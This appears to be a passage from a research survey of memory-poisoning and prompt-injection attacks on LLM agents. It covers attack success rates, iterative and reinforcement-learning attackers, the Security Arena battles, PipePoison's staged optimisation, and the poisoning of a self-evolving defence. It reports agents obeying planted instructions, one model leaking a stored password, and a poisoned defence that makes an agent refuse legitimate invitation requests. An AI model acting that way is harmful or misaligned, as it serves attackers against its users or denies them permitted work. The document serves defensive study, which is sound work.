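Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the text, probably because the model that extracts its facts dropped the instruction or made it too general. Once Mem0 had stored the text, it usually retrieved it in later sessions. Its 56.7% retrieval rate includes the roughly 39% of runs in which nothing was stored. If all runs were of similar length, this implies retrieval in about 93% of later sessions in the other runs. The lower action rate may have the same cause as the lower insertion rate, since a fact rewritten by a model can be weaker than the original instruction.

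These comparisons are between complete systems, each with its own settings. For example, A-MEM returned up to 5 notes per search and Mem0 up to 20 facts, so different settings could change the ranking.

Letta has twice Graphiti's task-level reach, but fewer of its runs were affected. It loads a small core memory in every session and also keeps a conversation history and an archive that it searches. Hostile text that gets into the core memory is therefore loaded whatever the user asks, which probably explains why Letta's failures were concentrated in a few runs. If each later session had carried an independent 15.3% chance of failure, about 65% of Letta runs would have failed at least once, given the lengths of the trajectories, but only 16.7% did. The same calculation for A-MEM gives about 75%, against a measured 45.7%. Both measured rates are lower evidently because planted memories differ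 greatly in strength.

### Where the entry is stored and what it contains

Xie and colleagues compared storage locations in 486 cross-session attack cases on an agent similar to OpenClaw. Content in files that the program loads by default came back in every later session. Content that the agent had to look up came back about half the time. In 79% of the retrieval failures, the agent never ran a search.

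The attacker's goal also mattered. Averaged over five models, attacks meant to plant a false fact succeeded from start to finish 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those meant to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for those meant to change how it chose between options. The invoice attack is in the second group, even though the stranger words it as a preference, because it adds a step to the assistant's work without changing how the assistant chooses between options.

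A false fact doesn't always last, however. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which covers 20 models, reports that planted facts get corrected when they contradict what the model learned in training, and that persistence depended on the kind of planted content, not the size of the model. Planted facts probably had a high success rate in the tests by Xie and colleagues because no model could have known the truth from training. For example, a model wouldn't know from training where a small firm sends its invoices.

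### When the agent writes new copies

A planted memory can come back in two ways. In *persistence*, the system retrieves the entry it wrote in the session where the hostile text arrived. In *propagation*, it retrieves another entry with the same content, which it created or rewrote in a later session.

MemoryDojo excludes retrieved memories from the record a memory system uses to write new ones, so the system cannot copy an old entry directly into a new one. New copies have to come from what the agent does and writes during its session, or from the memory system's own edits, such as A-MEM's revisions of existing notes.

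A planted memory propagates when the agent acts on it and saves a record of what it did, which closes the agent-side loop. For example, the invoice assistant might save a record of having forwarded an invoice. That record remains even if the user later finds and deletes the stranger's original entry.

Yang and colleagues found that planted content propagated in all five systems. Among sessions that retrieved any planted content, the share that retrieved at least one newer copy ranged from 18% for Graphiti to 40% for A-MEM. Most of these sessions also retrieved the original, and the share that retrieved only newer copies ranged from 1% to 8%. A-MEM and Memora had both the most propagation and the highest task-level reach. The same pattern would appear if actions create copies, so it doesn't show that the copies caused further actions.

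Yang and colleagues suggest that several memory entries with the same content can make an instruction look like an established requirement. Ahn and Chang (2026) provide some experimental support for this in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*. They studied teams of three GPT-5.4 nano agents that debate a question before answering it. The team saves records of questions it answered correctly and consults the three most similar records before the next debate. One hostile agent helps the team answer earlier questions correctly while adding a false claim about a later one.

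On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the team switched from the right answer to the attacker's on 18.1% of questions when the hostile agent made its false claim directly in the later debate, and on 60.2% when the claim was in a saved record and the hostile agent had left the team. The rates were 11.9% and 49.3% on medical exam questions, and 3.6% and 22.9% on harder reasoning questions. Ahn and Chang think the team switched less often on the reasoning questions because agents could work out the answer again for themselves.

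The saved record and the direct claim differed in more than their apparent source. The hostile agent had up to three chances to plant the claim, and every agent saw the retrieved records before the debate began, so repetition and timing may account for part of the gap. With a more selective memory system called G-Memory, the result on TruthfulQA reversed, with 13.9% for the saved record and 25.3% for the direct claim. This may be because agents often didn't see the planted record. Even in the full attack, where the hostile agent stayed and pointed to the record, G-Memory retrieved a planted record only about half the time.

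### Distance, unrelated work and earlier conversations

Yang and colleagues also tested planted memories under harder conditions. They appear to have used texts that an LLM had refined in advance, because the declines they report hold only against their single-domain results for refined texts. The rates below are percentages from the mixed-domain trajectories and can be compared with one another but not with the earlier table.

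| Memory system | Task-level reach, attacker's domain | Task-level reach, other domains | Behavioural reach, no history | Behavioural reach, after history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 22.3 | 3.5 | 46.8 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 10.9 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 38.1 | 6.4 | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 32.3 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 24.0 | 3.2 | 60.5 | 45.2 |

Changing the domain weakened the attack mostly by making the agent less likely to act on the planted content it retrieved. Letta returned planted content in 58% of sessions in the attacker's domain and 55% of sessions elsewhere, but the agent acted on 66% of those retrievals in the attacker's domain and 12% elsewhere. A request to find a hotel gives the agent little reason to transfer money, even when it has retrieved an instruction about transfers.

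Task-level reach also fell in four of the five systems between the first ten sessions after insertion and the sessions beyond the thirtieth, as newer entries competed for retrieval. In Letta, it stayed at about 15%. An entry in a memory that the program always loads doesn't compete for retrieval, so it may last until someone edits it.

In the history tests, the researchers loaded the memory with an average of 48 earlier conversations, about 500 messages, before the hostile text arrived. The systems still stored the hostile text about as often as before, but they retrieved it far less. A-MEM's retrieval rate fell from 70% to 38% and Letta's from 56% to 8%. None of Letta's 124 runs achieved the attacker's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced which new information Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised it. Core memory preserves a planted entry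 for dozens of sessions when the store starts empty, but if they are right, it is much harder to plant an entry there once it has other content.

Memora shows how different the two measures can be. After the history, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45.2% of runs. Runs averaged about 21 later tasks, and affected runs averaged two or three failures. At the invoice firm, the copying error would be rare enough that an employee might put it down to chance.

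The earlier conversations were general chat, such as requests for documentary recommendations, and rarely had much in common with the later tasks. Memories of similar work might compete more with the planted ones. When the researchers inserted refined texts halfway through single-domain trajectories, after the agent had done related tasks, task-level reach was 7% instead of 46% for Letta, but 25% instead of 21% for Mem0, so related memories don't protect every system.

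### Correct memories about the same patient

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested direct competition between true and false memory entries in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They repeated the MINJA attack on an agent that answers questions about health records and whose memory all the hospital staff share. The false entry is a rule that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number, so a later question about the first patient returns the second patient's data.

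When the agent's memory started empty, 50 variants of the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent started with six legitimate memories, two of them about the same patient, success fell to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama.

The agent used the three memories that needed the fewest single-character edits to match the new question. The false entries contained a second patient number, so they matched less closely than correct entries about the first patient. As a result, the false rule reached GPT-4o-mini much less often. Llama still accepted the rule in nearly every attempt, but Sunil and colleagues think the model followed the pattern of the correct examples instead.

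Retrieving more memories brought back much of the risk. As the number retrieved rose from 3 to 5 to 10, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 20% to 38% against GPT-4o-mini, and from 0% to 13% to 27% against Llama. A longer list leaves room for entries that match less well, including the false ones.

The test used only one pair of patients, one question and two older models. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack, but that depends on how many of those records would match the same question. Two entries about the right patient probably provided most of the protection in this test, and a newly admitted patient would have no such entries. An attacker can also tailor an entry to the search method, as in *MemPoison*, where the planted entry still came first among 7,000 genuine memories.

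### Spread between users

Because the hospital staff share one memory, a false rule saved during one employee's session applies to everyone's questions about that patient.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed with GPT-4o that this kind of spread can happen without an attacker. In one example, a user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the explanation, and another user who means the last calendar year gets the wrong patient count. Harmless conventions like this one changed the results in 60% and 71% of later users' runs on two sets of health records, and in 57% on a Slack workspace. The researchers chose later tasks that were related to the saved convention and that the agent otherwise got right, so these rates apply when a task doesn't fit a saved convention, which may happen much less often in ordinary use. Still, an attacker could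 pass off a false rule as an ordinary working habit.

How the agents shared information affected what spread. In the health-record agent, which reused saved solutions, data-processing rules such as rounding costs carried over in 67–69% of runs. In Slack, where the agent saw the whole conversation history, such rules caused errors in only 20% of runs, while habits about how to carry out a task caused errors in 67%.

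We can only infer how quickly a hostile entry would spread through a real office. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that corrupt content in a shared memory can spread faster than checks on individual agents can catch it, because every agent trusts the store. MemoryDojo can't test this because it gives each run its own memory. If twenty employees share a store and each starts one session a day, a planted entry gets as many chances in a day as in twenty days with one user. But those extra sessions also add competing memories, and no one has measured which effect is stronger.

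A planted memory can spread even when each assistant's memory is private, because people exchange documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates groups of 3 to 12 people, each with an assistant that can't communicate with the others or see their memories. One assistant reads a hostile document and saves its content. Later it includes that content in a document for a colleague, whose assistant reads and saves it too. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the content reached 60–80% of assistants, in chains of up to eight transfers.

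Those results depend on the assistants being able to send their documents to an outside service run by the attacker, which inserts a fresh copy of the hostile text into each document. When assistants have to pass the text on themselves, it degrades with every transfer because they shorten and paraphrase it. Blocking access to unapproved services would therefore remove the mechanism behind those results.

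The number affected also depends on how much assistants share. Assistants received an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants in the simulations with the least sharing and 4.6 in those with the most. If each transfer succeeds with probability $p$, one affected assistant passes the content to roughly $1.2p$ or $4.6p$ others, and the number affected grows only while this number is above one. That requires a success rate above 83% with the least sharing and above 22% with the most. These thresholds are rough because they ignore repeated contact between the same people and documents written before an assistant was affected.

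Disabling memory doesn't necessarily stop harmful goals from spreading through documents. In a study by Das et al. (2026), described by Lin and colleagues, agents received harmful goals through their system prompts, and some passed them on through shared files even with the memory interface disabled.

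## How do attackers learn from an agent's responses?

In most experiments so far, the attacker delivers one text and does nothing more. Real attackers can usually try again, and they do better if they can find out why the last attempt failed. How much they can learn depends on where their feedback comes from.

### Replies, side effects and private copies

| Source of feedback | What the attacker sees | Main drawback for the attacker |
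| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct replies | The agent's answers, including refusals, questions and anything it leaks | The operator can see the failed attempts too |
| Visible side effects | An email that arrives, a changed document, a notice that the system blocked an action | Near misses often leave no trace, and results can take weeks |
| Trials on a copy | What the copy stored, retrieved and did | The copy may behave differently from the real target |

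An attacker who is a user of the agent, or belongs to a group that shares it, sees its replies directly. When the agent explains why it refuses a request, the explanation helps this kind of attacker as well as honest users. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often told the user that a document contained a hidden instruction. A user who had planted the document would learn that the model had recognised the attack, and would try to make the next version look more ordinary.

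An attacker who publishes a web page with hostile text never sees the agent's reply, but can still get some feedback. Web servers normally log each request, so the attacker knows when something fetched the page and can sometimes tell that it was a program. If the text leads the agent to contact the attacker, for example by sending an email or opening a second page, the attacker knows that the whole attack worked. An attacker who publishes several versions, each with its own contact address, also knows which version worked.

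Silence is much harder to interpret. In the invoice example, if no invoice reaches the stranger, the attack may have failed at the write, retrieval or action stage, and each failure calls for a different correction. The assistant may also not have billed anyone yet. An attacker who waited three weeks for each result would get about 17 attempts a year.

Attackers can avoid the wait by practising on a copy. Hermes, OpenClaw and several of the memory systems described above are open source, so an attacker can install one, fill it with invented memories and inspect its memory after every attempt. These trials don't appear in the real target's logs, so David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls only helps catch attackers who practise on the target itself.

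Papers that test "adaptive" attackers don't always give them the same abilities. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates a *defence-adaptive* attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, from an *iterative-adaptive* attacker, who repeatedly queries the target and revises the attack. Someone who has read a product's security documentation can be defence-adaptive without sending a query.

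### How an iterative search works

Whatever the source of feedback, the attacker-side loop has the same four steps. The attacker proposes a text $p_k$, observes the feedback $y_k$, gives the attempt a score $s_k$ and revises, choosing the next text from the record so far:

$$p_{k+1} = R(p_1, y_1, s_1, \ldots, p_k, y_k, s_k)$$

The revision method $R$ can be a person's judgement, a set of rewriting rules or an LLM.

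The score matters because most early attempts fail, and the attacker needs to know which failures came close. Suppose one version of the stranger's email makes the assistant refuse outright, while another makes it draft a message with the invoice attached and then ask the user whether to send it. Neither leaks an invoice, but the second is the better one to build on. He and colleagues describe searches that automate this judgement with two LLMs, one that rewrites the attack and another that scores how close each run came to the attacker's goal. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the attacker model writes several variations of each candidate and the program drops those with low scores. A genetic search instead keeps a varied collection of candidates and alters them over many generations. Either can take hundreds of runs for a single task.

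Another approach trains the attacker model itself by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Two recent methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, have the attacker model write a group of texts for the same goal. Each text gets a reward $r$ of 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the method compares the reward with the rest of the group:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

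Here $\mu$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training makes texts with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. If two texts in a group of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so $A$ is about 1.7 for the successes and −0.6 for the failures. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the comparison provides no basis for making one text more likely than another.

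Against a well-defended agent, nearly every group may contain only failures. If one text in a thousand would work, a group of eight has no success 99.2% of the time, and the first success takes about 125 groups on average. Until then, the model learns nothing from the attack reward, so its attempts don't improve.

### A search that never found a signal

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they tested their defence. RAISED trains a model to respond to a tool result containing a hostile instruction as it would to the same result without it. On AgentDojo's prewritten attacks, it reduced the attack success rate against Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, from 39.5% to 1.0%. Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, using its published code. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero throughout.

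The paper leaves the failed runs out of its robustness results, explaining that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

That reading is right because a reward of zero has two possible explanations. Either no text that PISmith could plausibly write would beat the defence, or such texts exist but PISmith never found one to learn from. The method can work when it has early successes to learn from. He et al. report that it reached a 68.75% success rate while training against Qwen3-4B, a small model without a special defence. A score for near misses, or a more capable attacker model, might have got the search started against RAISED. Dhouib et al. say a more informative signal would have required changes to PISmith's procedure, which they considered outside the scope of their work.

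Attackers can also get stuck on a strategy that works. He et al. found that RL-Hammer and PISmith tend to discover one, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and then repeat it in different words. PISmith succeeded about twice as often as RL-Hammer in training against Qwen3-4B. But when the researchers trained agents to resist each method's attacks, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks fell for the strongest unseen attack 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. One working strategy may be enough for a criminal, but a developer looking for weaknesses to repair needs to find many, and a high success rate doesn't show that the search has found them.

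### Security Arena

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces Security Arena, in which one LLM attacks another, to measure what an attacker gains from direct replies. In each of its 21 scenarios, the defender has a task, the attacker controls one piece of the text the defender reads, and a program checks the defender's output for a specific violation. In one scenario, the defender decides whether a paper's review scores are high enough for a conference, and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal. The attacker wins if the defender accepts a paper that should be rejected.

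Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The researchers ran five battles for each of the nine pairings in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945. A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends at the first successful attack. The attacker keeps its earlier texts, the defender's replies and the checking program's feedback. The defender starts each round fresh, seeing only its job and the current text, so only the attacker can learn from earlier rounds.

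The attackers won 108 battles, and their success rate rose from 0–1% in the first round to 8–17% by the fifteenth, depending on the defender. In one battle over the rejected paper, the attacker won in the twelfth round by adding a section of supposedly corrected review scores to the rebuttal, which led Gemini to accept the paper. Attackers also won by asking for protected information indirectly. In one scenario, the defender's context contained a previous user's password, and the attacker asked for help testing a program that reads database addresses. Claude Opus said it couldn't share another user's credentials, then wrote out the password while explaining how to encode special characters.

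### With and without a record of past attempts

An attacker's success rate can rise over repeated attempts even if it learns nothing. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would win about 14% of 15-round battles. To control for this, Jain and colleagues gave every attacker up to 15 attempts but showed it its earlier texts and the defender's replies in only half of the battles. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 battles, compared with 0 of 36 for attackers without it. If history made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments.

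The control covered only three scenarios, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus as attackers and defenders. Claude Opus accounted for most of the effect, winning 11 of the 18 battles in which it attacked with history, while GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. Two of these 13 wins are doubtful because the defender was supposed to reject faulty code, but the attacker had repaired the code that the defender approved. Without those two, attackers won 11 of 36 battles, which is still well above zero.

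It is less clear what in the history helped. The attackers with history also saw the checking program's feedback, which a real attacker wouldn't have. And an LLM that can't see its previous attempts may keep writing much the same text, so history could help by preventing repetition, even if the attacker learned nothing from the replies. Testing an attacker that saw its own old texts but not the replies would have separated these explanations, but the control didn't include one.

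Security Arena also has no real tools, so the defender's answers, such as an approval or an address for a parcel, have no effect. Every attempt therefore produces a complete reply that the attacker can study immediately. The control is good evidence about an attacker who can converse with the agent or read its output, but weak evidence about the stranger who waits to see whether an invoice arrives. It also matters that the defender starts fresh each round, because in separate tests attackers did worse when it remembered earlier rounds. They also did worse when its instructions warned about suspicious late additions to a document.

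An attacker's success can depend on its software as well as its model. In a public competition on the same 21 scenarios, teams submitted their own attack and defence programs, all of which used the open model gpt-oss-20b. The best attack program's success rate was 23.3 percentage points higher than the worst's. In the main experiment, where every model used the same software, Claude Opus won 53 of 315 battles as the attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Models sometimes refuse to write attacks that a human attacker would write, so a model with few wins isn't necessarily bad at finding weaknesses.

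### Do successful attacks work on other models?

If attackers learn general facts about how to deceive language models, a text that beats one model should often beat another. Jain and colleagues tested this by taking the sequences of texts from 62 successful battles and sending every sequence to all three defenders, three times each, without letting an attacker revise the texts. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a sequence succeeded.

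| Sequence originally beat | Replayed against Claude Opus 4.6 | Replayed against GPT-5.4 | Replayed against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.4 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8 | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6 | 5.3 | 73.7 |

Overall, the sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% of trials against the others. More than half of the successes against other models came from sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 and were then tried on Gemini. Without that pairing, the rate against other models falls to about 5%. The pairing includes only 12 sequences, so its high success rate may reflect a few scenarios in which both models have the same weakness.

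Most of what the attackers learned therefore seems specific to a particular target, partly because the models have different weaknesses. In a follow-up with 60 battles per defender in each scenario, Claude Opus revealed the previous user's password in 30 battles and Gemini in 3, while Gemini accepted the rejected paper in 26 and Claude Opus in none. A forged score sheet that works on Gemini may fail against another model.

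About a third of the replays failed even against the original target. A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so some of the original wins were partly luck. The replay also used a stricter definition of success and included only battles that had met it, so the 67.2% success rate covers only attacks that had clearly worked at least once.

### Pooling several attackers

Different attackers might find different weaknesses. Against Claude Opus, the best single attacker produced 15 distinct successful texts, while all three together produced 25. The counts were 16 and 30 against GPT-5.4, and 24 and 53 against Gemini. Jain and colleagues report that the three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful texts as the best one alone, in three times as many battles.

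That count overstates the benefit of pooling, because it counts any two texts that aren't identical as distinct, and two models almost never write the same long text. The paper's full results also show which scenarios each attacker won, which is a more useful comparison. Against Claude Opus, the best single attacker won in 7 scenarios, and adding the other two attackers brought no new ones. Against GPT-5.4, pooling raised the number from 8 to 9, and against Gemini from 9 to 12. Even these gains might come from the extra battles, since no single attacker was given as many battles as the three had together.

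Still, a weak attacker can sometimes find attacks that a stronger one misses. GPT-5.4 had the fewest wins overall, but in a game where the defender played a merchant, it persuaded both Gemini and itself to give goods away. Claude Opus won none of its 15 battles as the attacker in that scenario. In a follow-up experiment, Claude Opus beat Gemini there in 10 of 15 battles but still never beat GPT-5.4, so part of the apparent difference between the attackers probably came from the small number of battles.

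### Practising on a copy with memory

An attacker who wants to plant a memory faces a harder search problem than one who wants a bad answer in the current session, because the result appears later and there are more ways to fail. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker a practice environment that showed it where each attempt failed. They built synthetic office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, separate from those in MemoryDojo, and kept changing the tools' names so that the attack couldn't depend on specific names.

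The search starts with a few simple hostile texts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model than the GPT-5.6 Luna agent under attack, receives the attacker's goal, a description of the memory system and a general account of the agent's work. In each round, Sol proposes revisions and explains which stage of the attack each is meant to improve. The program checks that the goal hasn't changed, then runs the best valid proposal through practice sessions with a fresh memory.

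The feedback includes how many later sessions the agent carried out the goal in and how many ordinary tasks it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol also receives rough evidence of whether the text was stored and retrieved, with a few examples that show the earliest point of failure. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the text that affected the most later tasks, provided the agent could still do nearly as much ordinary work as it did with a reference text.

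The table compares the simple and refined texts on single-domain task sequences, in percent.

| Memory system | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach | Action rate after retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letta | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 | 23.6 → 64.1 |
| A-MEM | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 | 23.4 → 47.1 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 | 13.9 → 29.3 |
| Memora | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 | 23.7 → 32.1 |
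| Graphiti | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 | 23.2 → 30.4 |

In Letta and A-MEM, the simple texts already reached the agent's context fairly often, and most of the gain from refinement came from making the agent more likely to act on them. In Mem0, refinement also raised the share of runs in which the text got into memory from 61% to 77%. Refinement made little difference in Graphiti. The short statements its searches return still left out the hostile text most of the time, and the retrieval rate fell slightly, from 33% to 31%.

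The refined texts were sometimes less conspicuous at first. The rate at which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in the same session it read the text fell from 23% to 4% of runs with Graphiti and from 21% to 10% with Mem0, though it rose slightly with Letta and Memora. The search rewarded only what happened in later sessions, so it didn't select for the immediate effect. But some refined texts did more damage to the agent's ordinary work, which a user might well notice. The share of tasks completed correctly fell from 69% to 54% with Letta and from 72% to 61% with A-MEM, despite the check during practice.

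Yang and colleagues also tried the refined texts on agents running other models. With GPT-5.4 mini, task-level reach was 49% for Memora but only 5% for Letta. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 39% for Memora and 35% for Letta. The refined texts can therefore work on other models, but it's unclear how much of the improvement carried over because simple texts weren't tested on them.

### When the attacker doesn't know the target system

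The MemoryDojo search assumes that the attacker knows which memory system to practise on. A web-page author often doesn't, and different agents may read the same page. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PipePoison, an attack designed for this situation. The attacker can't query the target, receives no feedback from it, and knows only the goal and the general subject of future requests, such as investment advice.

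The attacker builds local agents, fills each memory with 1,000 harmless entries about the subject, and scores the attack at each stage. Let $w$ measure how well the stored memory preserves the attacker's meaning and key terms, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $r$ be 1 if the system retrieves that memory for a practice request and 0 if it doesn't. The last score, $u$, compares what the agent does with and without the memory, and a value of 0.5 means that the memory made no difference. The program then calculates a loss for each stage:

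$$\ell_{\text{write}} = 1 - w, \qquad \ell_{\text{retrieve}} = w(1-r), \qquad \ell_{\text{act}} = wr(1-u)$$

The program works on the stage with the largest loss. Suppose the practice agent stores most of the false invoice preference but doesn't retrieve it, so $w = 0.9$ and $r = 0$. The losses are 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and the program tries to make the text better match billing requests. If the system then retrieves the memory but the agent ignores it, with $r = 1$ and $u = 0.5$, the losses become 0.1, 0 and 0.45, and the program works on persuading the agent to act.

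Zang and colleagues score the stages together because improving one can make another worse. In the four earlier attacks they examined, rewording the texts to make them easier to retrieve reduced the share that reached memory intact from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also rewrote the texts as they stored them, which reduced the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%.

When the practice system matched the target, the agent followed the planted memory in an average of 73.4% of cases across 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. This was 19.1 percentage points above the strongest earlier attack. To make texts that work more widely, Zang and colleagues refined each one on three practice systems at once, giving more weight to the systems and stages where the text did worst. These texts succeeded 71–72% of the time on the practice combinations and 66–69% on combinations that partly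 differed from them. On fully unfamiliar combinations, the method still beat the strongest earlier attack by 16 points.

These losses are much smaller than the drop from 67.2% to 11.8% in Security Arena. One reason may be that PipePoison looks for texts that work on several systems, whereas an attacker in Security Arena revises its text for one defender and stops as soon as it wins. Another may be that attacks carry over between memory systems more easily than between models. The tests behind the 66–72% figures changed the agent software and memory system but always used GPT-5.4, while Security Arena's replay changed the language model.

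PipePoison's results can't be compared directly with MemoryDojo's either. With Mem0, PipePoison succeeded 73–75% of the time, while the refined MemoryDojo texts affected 21% of later tasks. Zang and colleagues asked a question on the subject the attacker had planned for, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every later task, whether or not it gave the agent a reason to act on the planted memory. The two studies' results also differ on how much the memory system matters. PipePoison's success rates ranged only from 66% to 80% across the 12 matched combinations, but none of these included Graphiti, the system on which refinement achieved least in MemoryDojo.

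An attacker could also refine a few texts privately, then publish them to see which one visibly affects the real target. This would leave far fewer failed attempts in the operator's logs than searching entirely on the target. None of these experiments tested this combined approach.

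## What can go wrong when the agent itself learns from experience?

So far, the attacker has usually needed a particular statement to reach memory with its meaning intact. Self-evolving agents give attackers another route because they store general lessons about what happened in earlier runs. An attacker who can influence a run can influence the lesson, even if none of the attacker's own words are stored.

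### How a run becomes a rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a self-evolving agent as four parts that can change: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Call the four together $\theta$ (theta). After a task, the system has a record of the run, $\tau$, and some feedback, $r$, such as a test result, a user's rating or the agent's own assessment. An update function then produces the next version of the agent:

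$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$$

Most of the systems below change only the stored rules and skills. Learning from ratings can change the model too.

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) divides the work between two LLM-driven roles, a *solver* that carries out tasks and an *evolver* that reads the records and updates the skills. Saving a run as an example takes little interpretation, since the system can show it to the model during similar tasks. But to write a rule or a skill, the evolver has to decide which action made the run succeed or fail, and which future tasks the lesson applies to. One run is rarely enough to answer either question. Suppose the invoice assistant puts a purchase order number in the subject line and the client pays early. The evolver could conclude that every invoice needs the number, that only this client's invoices do, or that the number made no difference.

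An attacker can submit a task, or put text in a document that the solver will read, without compromising either the solver or the evolver. The solver acts on the input, the system accurately records what happened, and the evolver writes a lesson from that record. Because the evolver is part of the trusted software, the resulting skill looks like any other.

### A defence that learns from successful attacks

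*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) shows that this can happen to a security system. Its target is Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which learns rules from attacks that get through. As Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Evolving Defense*, SED leaves the model's weights (the numbers set during training) alone and works through a loop:

1. SED searches its library for the rules most relevant to the user's request. It adds three of them to the system prompt, along with any more general rules that cover them.
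2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A judge, which is an LLM that reads the whole record, decides whether the run was harmful. If it was, the judge describes the harm and points to the evidence. SED doesn't store harmless runs or refusals.
4. Another LLM, the synthesizer, turns the harmful run into rules. Each rule states when it applies, what to check for and how to respond.
5. An organizer places each new rule in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. It can merge similar rules or write a broader one to cover a group.

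The general rules are meant to catch new variants of an attack. On AgentDojo, SED cut the success rate of prompt injections against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before.

Noor and Jiang ran their attack in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. They hid an instruction to add an outside user to a private channel inside content that the agent would retrieve. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly called the run harmful. A good rule would have been to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but SED often wrote a broader rule under which membership changes were unsafe regardless of who requested them.

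The researchers then gave the agent, which used the open model Nemotron, five legitimate requests to invite people or add them to channels. They ran the whole experiment ten times. With a clean SED memory, the agent completed all 50 requests. After one poisoned run, it completed 18 of 50 and refused at least one request in every repetition. It still completed all four unrelated Slack tasks. The prompt injection failed in all 60 attempts, whereas without SED it had worked in all six contexts where they tried it.

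The clean memory also contained a rule learned from an ordinary injection, so the refusals came from this particular lesson rather than from security rules in general. The size of the effect is less certain. A second batch of ten repetitions gave a success rate of 52% instead of 36%, and each batch's 50 results aren't independent because the five requests in each repetition shared one memory. Every poisoned repetition in both batches produced at least one refusal, which is more convincing than the success rates.

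Further poisoned runs did not broaden the rule. Later harmless work raised the success rate to about 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule, and performance on requests to add several people at once remained impaired.

An operator could easily miss the problem. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so a drop from 100% to 36% on five of them lowers the overall average by only about 3 percentage points, and the security figures would look excellent. If SED protected the invoice assistant, and the stranger's email got one invoice forwarded, SED might learn a rule against sending invoices to outside addresses. That rule would stop further invoices from going to the stranger, but it would also stop the assistant from sending invoices to the firm's clients.

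Security engineers call this a loss of *availability*, meaning that people can't get legitimate work done, or can do so only with much more time or effort. In a loss of *integrity*, the agent does the work wrongly or does something the attacker wants. The poisoned SED lost availability but still protected against the original attack.

### Where the attack on SED fails

SED learns nothing from an injection that the agent ignores. Across Slack and banking tests, Nemotron followed the hidden instruction in 15 of 16 trials and gpt-oss-120b in 13 of 16, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never followed it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted in 16 separate banking trials, but the paper gives no count for Slack. When gpt-oss-120b followed the injection, it also later refused legitimate requests, but less consistently, because the synthesizer sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule.

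This limit may not hold against a persistent attacker. Zero successes in 16 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. Noor and Jiang also don't report refining their text against the resistant models. One success is enough to plant the rule, so the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts matters more than the chance per attempt.

The researchers also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, and all of them failed:

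- They tried to get the hostile instruction itself into a learned rule, but the synthesizer wrote a defensive rule instead of copying it.
- They added other memories to crowd out a useful rule. SED retrieves rules by relevance, so the useful one still ranked highly.
- They added related rules in the hope that the organizer would combine them into an unsafe one. The organizer kept or strengthened the protection.
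- They put false evidence of harmful actions, such as fake audit logs, in tool results. The judge rejected it in all ten cases.
- They split a harmful outcome into steps that looked harmless on their own. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

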